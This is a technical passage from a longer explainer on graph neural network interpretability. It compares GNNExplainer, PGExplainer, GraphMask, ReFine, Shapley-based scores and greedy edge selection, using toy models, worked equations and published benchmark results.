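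In the toy network with a = 0.02, this would remove the compromise value of 0.89. With b = 1, the entropy term pushes that weight upward with a slope of about 0.53, which far exceeds the size penalty of 0.02, so the weight goes to 1. The mask is then easier to turn into a subgraph but contains less information for ranking the edges.

However, individual weights don't start at exactly 0.5, and the random starting value can determine the result for edges that have little effect on the prediction. If an edge has no effect, only the penalties act on it, and its weight rises whenever θ(e) starts above aM/b. With 12 edges and DGL's defaults, this threshold is 0.06. In a graph of four nodes, DGL draws the starting values around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the weights of nearly half of the irrelevant edges would rise.

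The example in DGL's documentation fits this calculation. It explains one node's prediction in a subgraph with four nodes and 12 edges. Seven edges end up with weights above 0.8 and the other five with weights below 0.15. But the GNN has only one layer, so only edges that point to the explained node can affect its prediction. There are at most four such edges, so at least three of the seven with high weights are irrelevant. PyG avoids this error by giving a weight of 0 to every edge whose gradient is exactly 0 at the first step, but the weight of an edge with a tiny nonzero gradient can still rise.

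The search may also stop too early. All three libraries default to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. DGL and PyG use Adam, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of how steep the loss is. A parameter that starts at 0 therefore ends near 1 or −1, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.73 or 0.27. The parameters of edges with very different contributions can move by similar amounts, so the final order of the edges may depend heavily on their initial order. He and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.5 in one experiment to make sure the mask converged. Because the starting values are random, repeated runs can also return different masks for the same prediction.

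### When the mask follows the sign of the gradient

He et al. prove two results that connect GNNExplainer to the edge gradients of the previous section. Both concern GNNs that sum messages, have no bias terms, and choose between two classes.

The first result is that, for a GNN with a single linear layer, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges that contribute positively to the predicted class. In the toy network, these are the +3 and +1 edges. The proof measures the conditional entropy by −log p, as in the loss above. Even a small positive contribution is enough to include an edge, and the result does not establish which edges to keep if K is smaller than the number of positive ones.

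The other result allows more layers and nonlinear functions but considers one edge at a time. If ∂z/∂w(e) is positive for every value of w(e) from 0 to 1, the probability of the predicted class rises with the weight, so the best weight for that edge is 1. If the derivative is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. The result leaves out the penalties and holds the other weights fixed, whereas GNNExplainer changes all weights at once. He and colleagues acknowledge that looking at edges individually may miss dependencies between them.

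To see how close the match is in practice, He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with a rule called Positive Gradients, which scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.998 on the task of predicting whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. This GNN had one linear layer, as the first result requires, and they turned the entropy penalty off. Edges to neighbours of the same colour also contribute equally in this task, so ignoring the size of the gradients makes very little difference.

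The match was weaker on the four-layer GNN that predicted the distance to an infected node, where the average similarity was 0.847. Even this is less impressive than it looks, because a mask that gives every edge the same weight has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with Positive Gradients if 70% of the edges have positive gradients. GNNExplainer took 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003 in that experiment, so most weights cannot have moved far from 0.5. He et al. include a mask of all ones as a baseline, which makes this problem easier to spot.

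He and colleagues repeated the comparison on the eight real datasets from the previous section. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, so the assumption behind the second result is reasonable for those models. It fails for the graph classification models, where almost all gradients changed sign, yet the masks were still similar. They suggest that the penalties lead GNNExplainer to discard edges whose gradients are negative at full weight, even if those gradients later become positive. This is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

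If a mask mostly records gradient signs, a user could get nearly the same subgraph from one backward pass. He et al. suggest that this insensitivity to the size of the gradients may be why plain gradients sometimes outperform GNNExplainer on real data. Learning a mask can still identify an edge that the gradient at the intact graph misses. In the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − 2w₁), the gradient at w₁ = 1 is 0, but the output falls once w₁ drops below 0.5. With a small size penalty and no entropy penalty, the best mask therefore keeps the edge at a weight of 0.5.

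### Telling negative edges from irrelevant ones

An edge with a weight of 0 may have opposed the prediction or been irrelevant to it. GNNExplainer removes an opposing edge because doing so raises the probability of the predicted class. It removes an irrelevant edge because the size penalty lowers the edge's weight, and keeping the edge would not make the predicted class more likely. In the red and blue example, an edge to a blue neighbour and an edge to a grey one both end up at 0 when the GNN predicts "red". Someone who wants to know why a prediction was uncertain needs to tell these edges apart, since only the blue neighbours count against it.

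When there are two classes, He and colleagues fix this by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target. Edges that were evidence against the original class raise the probability of the other class, so the second mask keeps them. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives positive values to edges that support the original class, negative values to edges that oppose it, and values near 0 to irrelevant edges. On the red and blue task, this difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw edge gradients.

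The subtraction restores the signs of the contributions but not their sizes. In the toy network with a = 0.02 and no entropy penalty, the second mask gives both negative edges a weight of 1. The difference is then 1, 0.89, −1 and −1 for edges that contribute +3, +1, −1 and −2. Its cosine similarity with the true contributions is 0.91, even though the two negative edges are tied. With more than two classes, the user must also choose which alternative class to target, and each one requires another run. The signed gradient also distinguishes positive from negative edges, with far less computation.

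### The results of 2019

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic node classification datasets: BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Community. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, adds node features and has eight classes. They trained one GNN per dataset to at least 95% accuracy and measured how well each explainer's scores separated the edges of the planted motif from the rest. They set K to the size of the motif.

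Ying and colleagues used two baselines. The first scored each edge by the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to that edge, and the second by the edge's average attention weight across layers. Only a GAT has these attention weights, so they trained a separate GAT for the second baseline, which therefore explained that GAT rather than the original GNN.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
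|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

Ying and colleagues report an average gain in accuracy of 17.1% and a maximum of 43.0%. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The average covers both baselines on all four datasets, and the maximum is the improvement over attention on Tree-Grid, from 0.612 to 0.875. The gradient alone was the better baseline on all four datasets, and the average gain over it is 13.1%. The gain over the gradient is about 5% on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and 31% on Tree-Grid, which accounts for most of the average.

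On real data, the evidence was a few drawings. In molecules, GNNExplainer highlighted the carbon rings and chemical groups mentioned earlier. In Reddit question-and-answer threads, it picked out two or three experts answering many people, and in other Reddit discussions it picked out tree-like patterns of replies. Luo and colleagues later showed a molecule for which GNNExplainer selected carbon rings but only part of an NO2 group. Individual drawings can't establish how often it selects a whole chemical group rather than part of one.

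## Training a network to score edges for many predictions

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. An amortised explainer instead trains one network on many predictions, then uses it to score the edges of new graphs without retraining. The best-known example is PGExplainer (Luo et al., 2020). Like GNNExplainer, it leaves the trained GNN unchanged.

### From node embeddings to edge scores

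PGExplainer runs the frozen GNN on the whole graph and takes each node's final representation h, also known as its embedding. A small network, the scorer, turns the embeddings of an edge's two ends into a score ω, which can be any number. For graph classification, the score of the edge between nodes i and j is

ω(i, j) = MLP([h_i; h_j]),

where MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary neural network, here with one hidden layer, and the brackets join the two embeddings end to end. In node classification, the scorer also receives the embedding of the node v whose prediction it explains, so an edge can get different scores for different nodes:

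ω(i, j) = MLP([h_i; h_j; h_v]).

Luo and colleagues used embeddings of 20 numbers and a hidden layer of 64 units, so their scorer for graph classification has 2,689 parameters. Learning a separate GNNExplainer mask for each molecule in their Mutagenicity data would take 266,894 parameters, one for every directed edge.

Because all edges share one scorer, edges whose end nodes have the same embeddings get the same score. If a molecule has two interchangeable nitro groups, PGExplainer scores them equally, whereas random starting values can lead GNNExplainer to score one higher. The scorer also doesn't receive the type of an edge, so it can distinguish a single bond from a double bond only if the embeddings reflect the difference. Swapping the end nodes i and j changes the scorer's input, so the two arcs of an undirected edge can get different scores. The Dive into Graphs (DIG) library averages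 the weights of the two arcs.

### Sampling a soft subgraph

During training, PGExplainer treats the explanation as a random graph. Each edge e is present with probability θ(e) = σ(ω(e)), independently of the others, so the probability of a subgraph S is

P(S) = Π θ(e) over the edges in S × Π (1 − θ(e)) over the edges outside S.

GNNExplainer makes the same independence assumption but replaces the random graphs with their average, while PGExplainer draws samples. Sampling edges independently still can't represent a choice between two nitro groups. If each group is treated as a single edge with a probability of 0.5, only half the samples contain exactly one group, and a quarter contain neither. Methods that pick edges one after another, for instance by reinforcement learning, can make the second choice depend on the first.

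A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so Luo and colleagues sample a soft weight instead. They draw a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and compute

w(e) = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω(e))/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 and 1. For an edge with a score of 1 and a temperature of 0.5, a draw of ε = 0.3 makes log ε − log(1 − ε) equal to −0.847, so the weight is σ(0.153/0.5) = 0.576. A draw of 0.7 gives σ(1.847/0.5) = 0.976. As the temperature approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 for draws above 0.269 and 0 for draws below it, so the edge stays in the graph with probability σ(1) = 0.731.

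| Temperature | Weight for a draw of 0.3 | Weight for a draw of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.716 |
| 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.976 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.000 |

Low temperatures produce graphs that look more like real subgraphs, but they make the scorer harder to train. Luo and colleagues found that relatively high temperatures worked well, and they lowered the temperature τ from 5 to 2 during training. At a temperature of 5, 90% of the example edge's weights lie between 0.40 and 0.69, so the GNN receives graphs with many half-present edges, unlike the graphs it was trained on.

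Dive into Graphs uses the noise only during training. To explain a graph, it computes σ(ω) for every edge. Since σ preserves the order of the scores, the top K edges are the K edges with the highest ω.

### Matching the GNN's own output

The scorer learns by comparing the GNN's output on each sampled graph with its output on the whole graph. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ Σₛ Σ_c p_c(Gᵢ) log p_c(Sᵢₛ) + penalties,

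where i runs over the training graphs, s over the samples drawn from each graph, and c over the classes. p_c(Gᵢ) is the probability that the GNN gives to class c for the whole graph, and p_c(Sᵢₛ) is the probability for the sample. With one sample per graph, the training procedure is:

```
input: trained GNN, training graphs, number of epochs T, size K
for every training graph G:
    run the GNN and store the node embeddings and class probabilities p(G)
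repeat T times:
    τ ← next temperature in the schedule
    for every training graph G:
        for every edge e:  ω(e) ← scorer(embeddings of the ends of e)
        for every edge e:  draw ε and compute w(e)
        p(S) ← class probabilities when w(e) multiplies the messages on e
        add the cross-entropy of p(S) against p(G), and the penalties, to L
    change the scorer's parameters by one gradient step that lowers L
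to explain a new graph:
    run the GNN, compute ω(e) for every edge, return the K highest
```

The scorer is trained to match the GNN's own output because the aim is to explain the GNN, including its mistakes. The Mutagenicity classifier of Luo and colleagues classified 87% of its training molecules correctly. If the scorer were trained on the true labels, it would learn from the other 13% to find edges that push the GNN towards a class it did not predict. The GNN's output is also available for unlabelled graphs.

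The example in PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer* uses the "phenomenon" setting, so users have to supply the predicted classes as the target themselves, and they can supply the wrong target without noticing.

Implementations also differ in the loss. Dive into Graphs uses only −log p for the predicted class, as GNNExplainer does. In the four-edge toy network, keeping only the +3 and +1 edges lowers this loss from 0.31 to 0.02 but raises the paper's loss from 0.58 to 1.09, because the probability rises above its original value. The two losses are almost the same when the GNN gives the predicted class a probability near 1, but can otherwise favour different edges.

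The penalties on size and entropy have the same purpose as in GNNExplainer. Luo and colleagues describe the size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of the scores ω. Taken literally, this penalty would pull every score towards 0 and every edge probability towards 0.5, which does not make the explanation smaller. Dive into Graphs makes the explanation smaller by penalising the sum of the sampled weights instead.

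Luo and colleagues also propose two optional penalties. The budget penalty is

R = ReLU(Σ w(e) − B),

which is zero until the total weight exceeds a budget B. Ten edges with a weight of 0.5 use up the same budget as five with a weight of 1, so B does not limit the number of edges. The connectivity penalty applies to pairs of edges that share a node. For edges with weights w and w′, it is

−[(1 − w) log(1 − w′) + w log w′].

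The penalty is 0.33 for two neighbouring edges that both have weights of 0.9 or both have weights of 0.1, but 2.08 if one has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. It therefore pushes neighbouring edges to be both in or both out of the explanation, but does not guarantee a single connected piece. Luo and colleagues left both penalties out of their main experiments. They tried the connectivity penalty on one prediction in a version of BA-Shapes with extra random edges, and the drawings showed a more connected subgraph.

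### The results of 2020 and the cost of training

Luo and colleagues compared PGExplainer with GNNExplainer, two gradient methods and attention weights on six datasets. PGExplainer had the highest AUC on every dataset for finding the planted motifs or chemical groups. Its relative gains in AUC over the best baseline reached 13.0% in node classification and 24.7% in graph classification. It was also up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. On the synthetic datasets, PGExplainer did well even without the size and entropy penalties, except on BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important.

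The factor of 108 excludes the scorer's training time. Luo and colleagues justify this by showing that training on only a few examples already gives a fairly good AUC on new ones. Increasing the number of training examples from 1 to 30 raised the AUC and made it vary less between runs.

PGExplainer saves time over GNNExplainer only if it explains enough predictions to make up for its training. Each training step on one graph takes a forward and a backward pass through the GNN, like a step of GNNExplainer. Training on 30 graphs for 30 epochs, with one sample each, takes 900 steps, as many as GNNExplainer takes to learn nine masks at 100 steps each. Training on 80% of the Mutagenicity molecules would take about 104,000 steps, as many as 1,040 masks. PGExplainer would therefore start to save time after roughly ten explanations in the first case and a thousand in the second. Plain gradients are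 also fast and need no training, so speed is a reason to prefer PGExplainer to GNNExplainer but not to plain gradients.

A scorer is also specific to the GNN and task it was trained for. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (2022) objects that a GNN that performs several tasks therefore needs a separate scorer for each. A retrained GNN needs a new scorer too, because retraining changes what the embeddings mean.

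The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the empirical results "really strong" but asked Luo and colleagues to ensure that others could reproduce them. The meta-reviewer also asked them not to describe the explanations as "global", which was fair because the shared scorer still outputs one subgraph for one input rather than a general rule that the GNN follows.

### Replications and sensitivity to settings

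Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (*Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, 2022) ran the original code with its original settings on a GIN and got different results from the original paper. The AUC was 0.99 on BA-2Motifs and 0.63 ± 0.18 on Mutagenicity, where the range includes the 0.5 expected from random scores and the masks covered 30 ± 25% of the edges. Part of the difference may come from the GNN, because a scorer that works on one network's embeddings may not work on another's. The project's code page, flyingdoog's *PGExplainer*, makes a similar point about another replication, which used different GCN models.

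The settings vary widely between implementations. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predictions of missing links in knowledge graphs (networks of facts), uses PGExplainer as a baseline and sets its learning rate, penalties and temperatures separately for each of four datasets.

| Setting | Luo and colleagues | Dive into Graphs (default) | *RAW-Explainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.00005 to 0.001 |
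| Size penalty | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 to 5 |
| Entropy penalty | 1 | 0.0005 | 2 to 4 |
| Starting temperature | 5 | 5 | 2 to 4 |

Implementations sum or average the penalties over different things, so the penalties are not directly comparable. Dive into Graphs, for example, averages the entropy over all pairs of nodes, including pairs without an edge. In a molecule with 30 atoms and 61 arcs, this makes an already small penalty about 15 times weaker. A poor result for PGExplainer may therefore reflect its settings rather than the method, and a fair comparison requires tuning those settings for each dataset.

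A shared scorer can also collapse, giving nearly every edge a weight close to 0. If removing every edge barely changes the GNN's output, an empty mask has the lowest loss because it avoids the size penalty. Guerra and colleagues note that PGExplainer fails when the GNN relies only on node features. Collapse is hard to reverse because a weight near 0 barely responds to changes in its score. The slope of the weight w with respect to the score is w(1 − w)/τ, which at a temperature τ of 2 is 0.125 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.005 for a weight of 0.01.

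Guerra and colleagues observed nearly empty masks in their version of PGExplainer, built for GNNs that split each graph into many subgraphs. This version samples hard masks during training but computes the gradients as if they were soft. In 4 of 16 configurations, the final masks covered an average of 2% of the edges or less. They suggest that merging the masks of many subgraphs may obscure the individual contributions, so the scorer may not be the only cause. One configuration on BA-2Motifs had a mask size that rounded to 0% but still had an AUC of 0.74, since the AUC depends only on the order of the weights. Top-K selection also hides the problem, because it returns K edges however small their weights are. PGExplainer users can check for it by looking at the average weight before sorting.

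PGExplainer is often more stable than GNNExplainer. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran three instances of each explainer on the same GNN and compared their top ten edges. Any two instances of GNNExplainer agreed on about six or seven of the ten, and PGExplainer's instances consistently agreed on more. However, Guerra and colleagues' results on Mutagenicity show that PGExplainer is not more stable in every setting, and a stable scorer can still make the same mistake every time.

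### GraphMask and the problem of hindsight

A search for edges that reproduce a known prediction can find ones that do so for a different reason than the GNN's. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, call this hindsight bias. They demonstrate it on star graphs, in which coloured edges join a central node to 6 to 12 others. The GNN predicts whether a graph has more edges of one colour than another, such as more black edges than blue.

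The GNN has to count both colours, and the trained network did so without errors. But if a graph has four black edges and two blue ones, a single black edge is enough to get the same answer, because black edges still outnumber blue ones. When black edges are not in the majority, a graph with no edges gives the right answer. These subgraphs are sufficient and as small as possible, but they do not show which edges the GNN counted.

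GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose, uses a gate to decide whether each message is needed. The gate for the edge from u to v in layer ℓ is

z(u→v, ℓ) = g(h_u(ℓ−1), h_v(ℓ−1), m(u→v, ℓ)),

where g is a small network trained on many graphs. It receives only what the GNN itself has when it computes the message. It therefore cannot keep one black edge and drop the others, because it has no information about the others. Nor can it drop all the blue edges whenever black is in the majority, because it does not know which colour is. PGExplainer also shares its scorer across graphs, but the scorer receives the final embeddings. In node classification, these include h_v, from which the GNN computes its prediction, so the scorer has access to the answer.

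GraphMask also differs in how it removes edges. A closed gate replaces the message instead of deleting it:

m̃(u→v, ℓ) = z · m(u→v, ℓ) + (1 − z) · b(ℓ),

where b(ℓ) is a learned vector that is the same for every edge in the layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues do this because a GNN can become unstable when a node has far fewer neighbours than the nodes it was trained on. An edge with a closed gate still counts as a neighbour but no longer carries information of its own. The drawback is that the selected edges may not reproduce the prediction if someone simply deletes all the others.

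The gates can be exactly 0, which matters because even a small nonzero weight can pass on information. GraphMask samples a soft weight much as PGExplainer does, stretches its range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, for instance, a sampled weight of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0. The score of an edge in a layer is the probability that its gate is not 0.

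Instead of a fixed size penalty, GraphMask limits how far the output may move. It minimises the number of open gates on the condition that the divergence D between the original and the masked output stays within a tolerance β. The objective is

max over λ ≥ 0, min over g and b: Σ [number of nonzero gates + λ(D − β)],

where the sum runs over the training graphs. While the outputs differ by too much, λ rises and makes the difference more costly. When they are close enough, λ falls and more gates can close. A tolerance is easier to interpret than a price per edge. However, all graphs share one λ, so the limit applies to the total, and the output can move further on individual graphs.

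### How far shared training removes hindsight

The colour task has a known answer, since the GNN needs all the edges of the two colours in question and no others. Precision is the share of selected edges that the GNN needs, recall is the share of needed edges that the method selects, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
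| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask trained on many graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Shared training helps GraphMask here, but integrated gradients explain each prediction separately and still reach an F1 of 90.8. Hindsight bias therefore comes from searching for a small sufficient subgraph, not from explaining one prediction at a time. The main problem with integrated gradients was that their scores varied with the size of the graph, so no single threshold worked for all graphs.

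The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of shared training. The version fitted to each graph optimises its gates directly, so it lacks both the shared network and the restriction on what that network receives. The information bottleneck method trains a shared network that has access to later layers, and its F1 was only 52.6. This suggests that sharing alone is not enough, although the method also uses soft gates and adds noise instead of removing messages. The comparison did not include PGExplainer.

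Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar difference in a real three-layer GNN that answers questions by combining facts from several documents. With one network shared across examples, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. About half of the edges it kept were in the bottom layer. When they fitted GraphMask separately to each example, only 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top one. Removing the bottom layer's edges lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, so the shared version matches the GNN's behaviour much better. Its decisions were also fairly consistent across five random seeds.

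*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, the 2022 survey, reports contrary results. On three citation networks, where nodes are papers and edges are citations, GraphMask did better when fitted to each prediction than when trained across predictions. For PGExplainer, the choice made little difference. The table gives the survey's results for one of the networks, Cora, with GraphMask fitted to each prediction and PGExplainer trained across many. Each cell contains Fid+, followed by the change in accuracy when the GNN receives only the explanation, both averaged over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.95.

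| GNN | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.391 / −0.273 | 0.216 / −0.479 | 0.578 / −0.024 |
| GAT | 0.450 / −0.218 | 0.200 / −0.349 | 0.228 / −0.012 |
| GCNII (64 layers) | 0.283 / +0.019 | 0.107 / +0.003 | 0.602 / −0.161 |

PGExplainer had the lowest Fid+ with all three GNNs, and its explanations preserved accuracy least well for the GCN and the GAT. GraphMask has an advantage partly because it gates each layer separately. In a two-layer GCN, for instance, an edge between two of v's neighbours can affect v's prediction only in the first layer, so GraphMask can drop it from the second without changing v's prediction.

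These results do not refute the argument about hindsight, because both measures reward edges that control or preserve the output, and a subgraph chosen with hindsight can preserve it perfectly. In the colour task, for example, a single black edge would leave accuracy unchanged. Shared training with restricted inputs prevented the bias where the right answer was known, and its results agreed with the layer test on the question-answering model. It does not prevent the bias in every case, since a shared scorer with access to the prediction can still learn to select only the evidence that supports it.

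### Adjusting a shared scorer to each graph

The opposite risk is that a shared scorer highlights edges that usually matter for a class, even when the GNN relied on different edges in a particular graph. *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2021) addresses this with ReFine, which trains shared scorers first and then tunes them on the graph to be explained.

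ReFine trains a separate scorer for each predicted class. Each scorer has its own GNN to compute embeddings, whereas PGExplainer takes them from the frozen GNN. The loss combines PGExplainer's cross-entropy with a contrastive term, which makes explanations similar for graphs of the same class and different for graphs of different classes. To tune the scorer, ReFine samples a fixed number of edges according to their probabilities and trains on whether the GNN reproduces its prediction from them. Sampling gives edges with low scores a chance to be selected. Two nitrogen–oxygen bonds from the same NO2 group, for example, may indicate mutagenicity better than two higher-scoring bonds from different groups.

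Wang and colleagues tested each step on four graph classification datasets. They gave the GNN the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the edges, recorded how often it reproduced its original prediction, and computed the area under the resulting curve. In VG-5, each graph describes the objects in a photograph and their relations. The MNIST graphs represent handwritten digits, and BA-3Motif is a version of BA-2Motifs with three motifs.

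| Method | Mutagenicity | VG-5 | MNIST | BA-3Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.535 | 0.528 |
| PGExplainer | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.504 | 0.586 |
| One scorer per class | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.526 | 0.610 |
| … with the contrastive term | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.587 | 0.616 |
| … and tuning on each graph (ReFine) | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.636 | 0.630 |

PGExplainer did worse than GNNExplainer on all three real datasets, although Wang and colleagues had tuned the settings of both. On Mutagenicity, most of ReFine's improvement over PGExplainer came from using separate scorers with their own embeddings, and tuning on each graph added only 0.010. This per-graph tuning helped most on MNIST, where it added 0.049.

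Tuning also brings back some of GNNExplainer's computation and the risk of hindsight. ReFine uses the predicted class to choose a scorer and then adjusts that scorer to reproduce the prediction, which is also what the test measures. On BA-3Motif, where the motif is known, tuning raised the share of motif edges found among the top five only from 0.299 to 0.304. The larger gains in reproducing predictions may therefore not mean the explanations are closer to what the GNN used.

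More recent work tries to make the selected edges form a coherent subgraph. OPEN, the method in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), estimates a probability for each node and each edge and uses both to build a connected explanation. In the paper's example drawings from a synthetic dataset, all but one of the methods found nodes relevant to the prediction, so OPEN's visible advantage was its connected subgraph. OPEN's Fid+ tended to be higher for denser explanations, so a fair comparison with PGExplainer has to use explanations of the same size.

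## Selecting edges that work together

Gradient methods, masks and shared scorers compute edge scores differently, but they all select the K edges with the highest individual scores, regardless of how those edges interact. One edge may matter only if a second edge is present, and another may add nothing once its substitute has been selected. In both cases, the top K edges can form a poor explanation.

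### AND and OR

Two models with two edges each are enough to show the problem. The AND model outputs 1 only if both edges are present, and the OR model outputs 1 if at least one of them is:

- AND: z = w₁w₂;
- OR: z = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂.

A GNN resembles the AND model if its prediction depends on a complete ring, and the OR model if either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction.

In the AND model, deleting either edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each edge a score of 1, even though adding either edge alone to an empty graph leaves the output at 0. In the OR model, as in the earlier saturated unit with two sufficient edges, each edge scores 0 because the other edge is enough to keep the output at 1, although deleting both lowers the output to 0.

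The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids choosing between the full and the empty graph. It averages an edge's effect over every order in which one could add the edges:

φ(e) = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M! · [z(S ∪ {e}) − z(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other edges. With two edges, there are only two orders. In the AND model, the edge that comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1. In the OR model, it is the other way round. Each edge comes first once, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both models.

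| Quantity | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when one edge is deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Gain when one edge is added to the empty graph | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when both edges are deleted | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each edge | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradient of each edge | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction between the edges | +1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients give the same result because the derivative along the path is α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both average 1/2. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the general identity behind this. The Shapley value is an integral along the same straight path, provided the output at fractional weights is a polynomial that is linear in each weight separately. The two formulas above have this form, but a real GNN usually does not, so its integrated gradients can differ from its Shapley values.

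Refining these methods would not break the tie. If the scores must add up to the total and interchangeable edges must score equally, two interchangeable edges that together produce an output of 1 must get 1/2 each. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Shapley value as splitting each interaction evenly among its members. Each AND edge is worth 0 alone and gets half of an interaction of +1, while each OR edge is worth 1 alone and gets half of an interaction of −1, so all of them score 1/2.

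To tell the two cases apart, one has to measure the interaction itself:

I(1, 2) = z(both) − z(only edge 1) − z(only edge 2) + z(neither).

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, average such differences over all sets of other nodes. A positive value indicates synergy and a negative value indicates redundancy. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the starker example of a network that outputs a high value only if exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated gradients returns the same scores when both inputs are on as when both are off, but a pairwise version of the method distinguishes the two cases.

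Combining the two models shows what this does to top-K selection. Let edges a and b form an AND pair worth 1, and c and d an OR pair worth 1.2:

z = w_a w_b + 1.2(w_c + w_d − w_c w_d).

The best three edges to keep are a, b and one of c and d, with an output of 2.2.

| Score | a and b | c and d | Top three | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion from the whole graph | 1 | 0 | a, b and c or d | 2.2 |
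| Addition to the empty graph | 0 | 1.2 | c, d and a or b | 1.2 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradient | 0.5 | 0.6 | c, d and a or b | 1.2 |

Selecting edges by Shapley value wastes one of the K places on a duplicate edge and another on one edge of a pair without the other. Selecting by deletion score works here, but at K = 1 it picks a or b. The model outputs 0 with either of those edges alone, whereas it would output 1.2 with c or d.

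### Adding edges one at a time

A natural remedy is to score each candidate given the edges already selected. Wang and colleagues build RC-Explainer on this idea. With p(X) again the probability of class c when only the edges in X remain, the score of edge e after a selection S is

A(e | S) = p(E) · log[p(S ∪ {e})/p(S)].

Since p(E) is the same for every candidate, the best edge is the one that raises the probability most. A greedy search starts with no edges, tries adding each remaining edge, keeps the best one and repeats until it has K edges. Selecting 5 of 30 edges takes 140 runs of the GNN instead of the 142,506 that an exhaustive search needs, and selecting 10 takes 255.

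Greedy search handles the OR pair well, because d adds nothing once c is selected, but it does not handle the AND pair, because neither a nor b adds anything alone. In the four-edge model, it starts with c or d, and then the three remaining edges all have zero gain. Whether it ends at 2.2 or 1.2 depends on how the software breaks the tie.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value, but only if adding an edge never lowers the value and an edge's gain never grows as the selection grows. The AND pair violates the second condition. *Scaffold* (2026), which thins out graphs rather than explaining predictions, proves that its own objective also violates this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. *ATEX-CF* (2026), an explainer that looks for a smallest set of edge changes that flips a prediction, assumes that a change's effect shrinks as the set grows and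 infers that the smallest set is unique. The AND model has two such sets, since deleting either edge flips the prediction.

RC-Explainer replaces the trial of every candidate with a policy network, which learns from many graphs which edge to add next. A GNN of its own computes node representations, and a small network combines those at the two ends of an edge with the edge's features. Another network, separate for each class, compares the result with a representation of the current selection and outputs a probability for every remaining edge. Because the choice of an edge has no useful gradient, Wang and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning. The reward for adding e is

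- A(e | S) + 1 if the GNN predicts class c from S ∪ {e};
- A(e | S) − 1 otherwise.

The paper's example is a molecule that the GNN classifies as mutagenic. A single N=O bond gives a probability of 0.72, and two N=O bonds, which form a nitro group, give 0.95. The N–C bond that a gradient method ranks highest gives 0.31, and adding a C=C bond raises this only to 0.35. If p(E) is close to 1, the reward is about 0.28 + 1 = 1.28 for adding the second N=O bond and about 0.12 − 1 = −0.88 for adding the C=C bond. Most of this gap comes from the predicted-class term, which is +1 or −1, rather than from the conditional score.

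The example gives good reason to prefer the N=O bonds, but it does not show that they work together. The second bond adds 2.0 to the log-odds. If each bond alone gives a probability of 0.72 and their effects on the log-odds are additive, a graph without bonds would have a probability of 0.26. A higher value for the empty graph would indicate synergy, and a lower one redundancy. The four published probabilities are not enough to determine which applies. In a drawing of its choices for one molecule, RC-Explainer selects one N=O bond from each of two nitro groups before completing either group.

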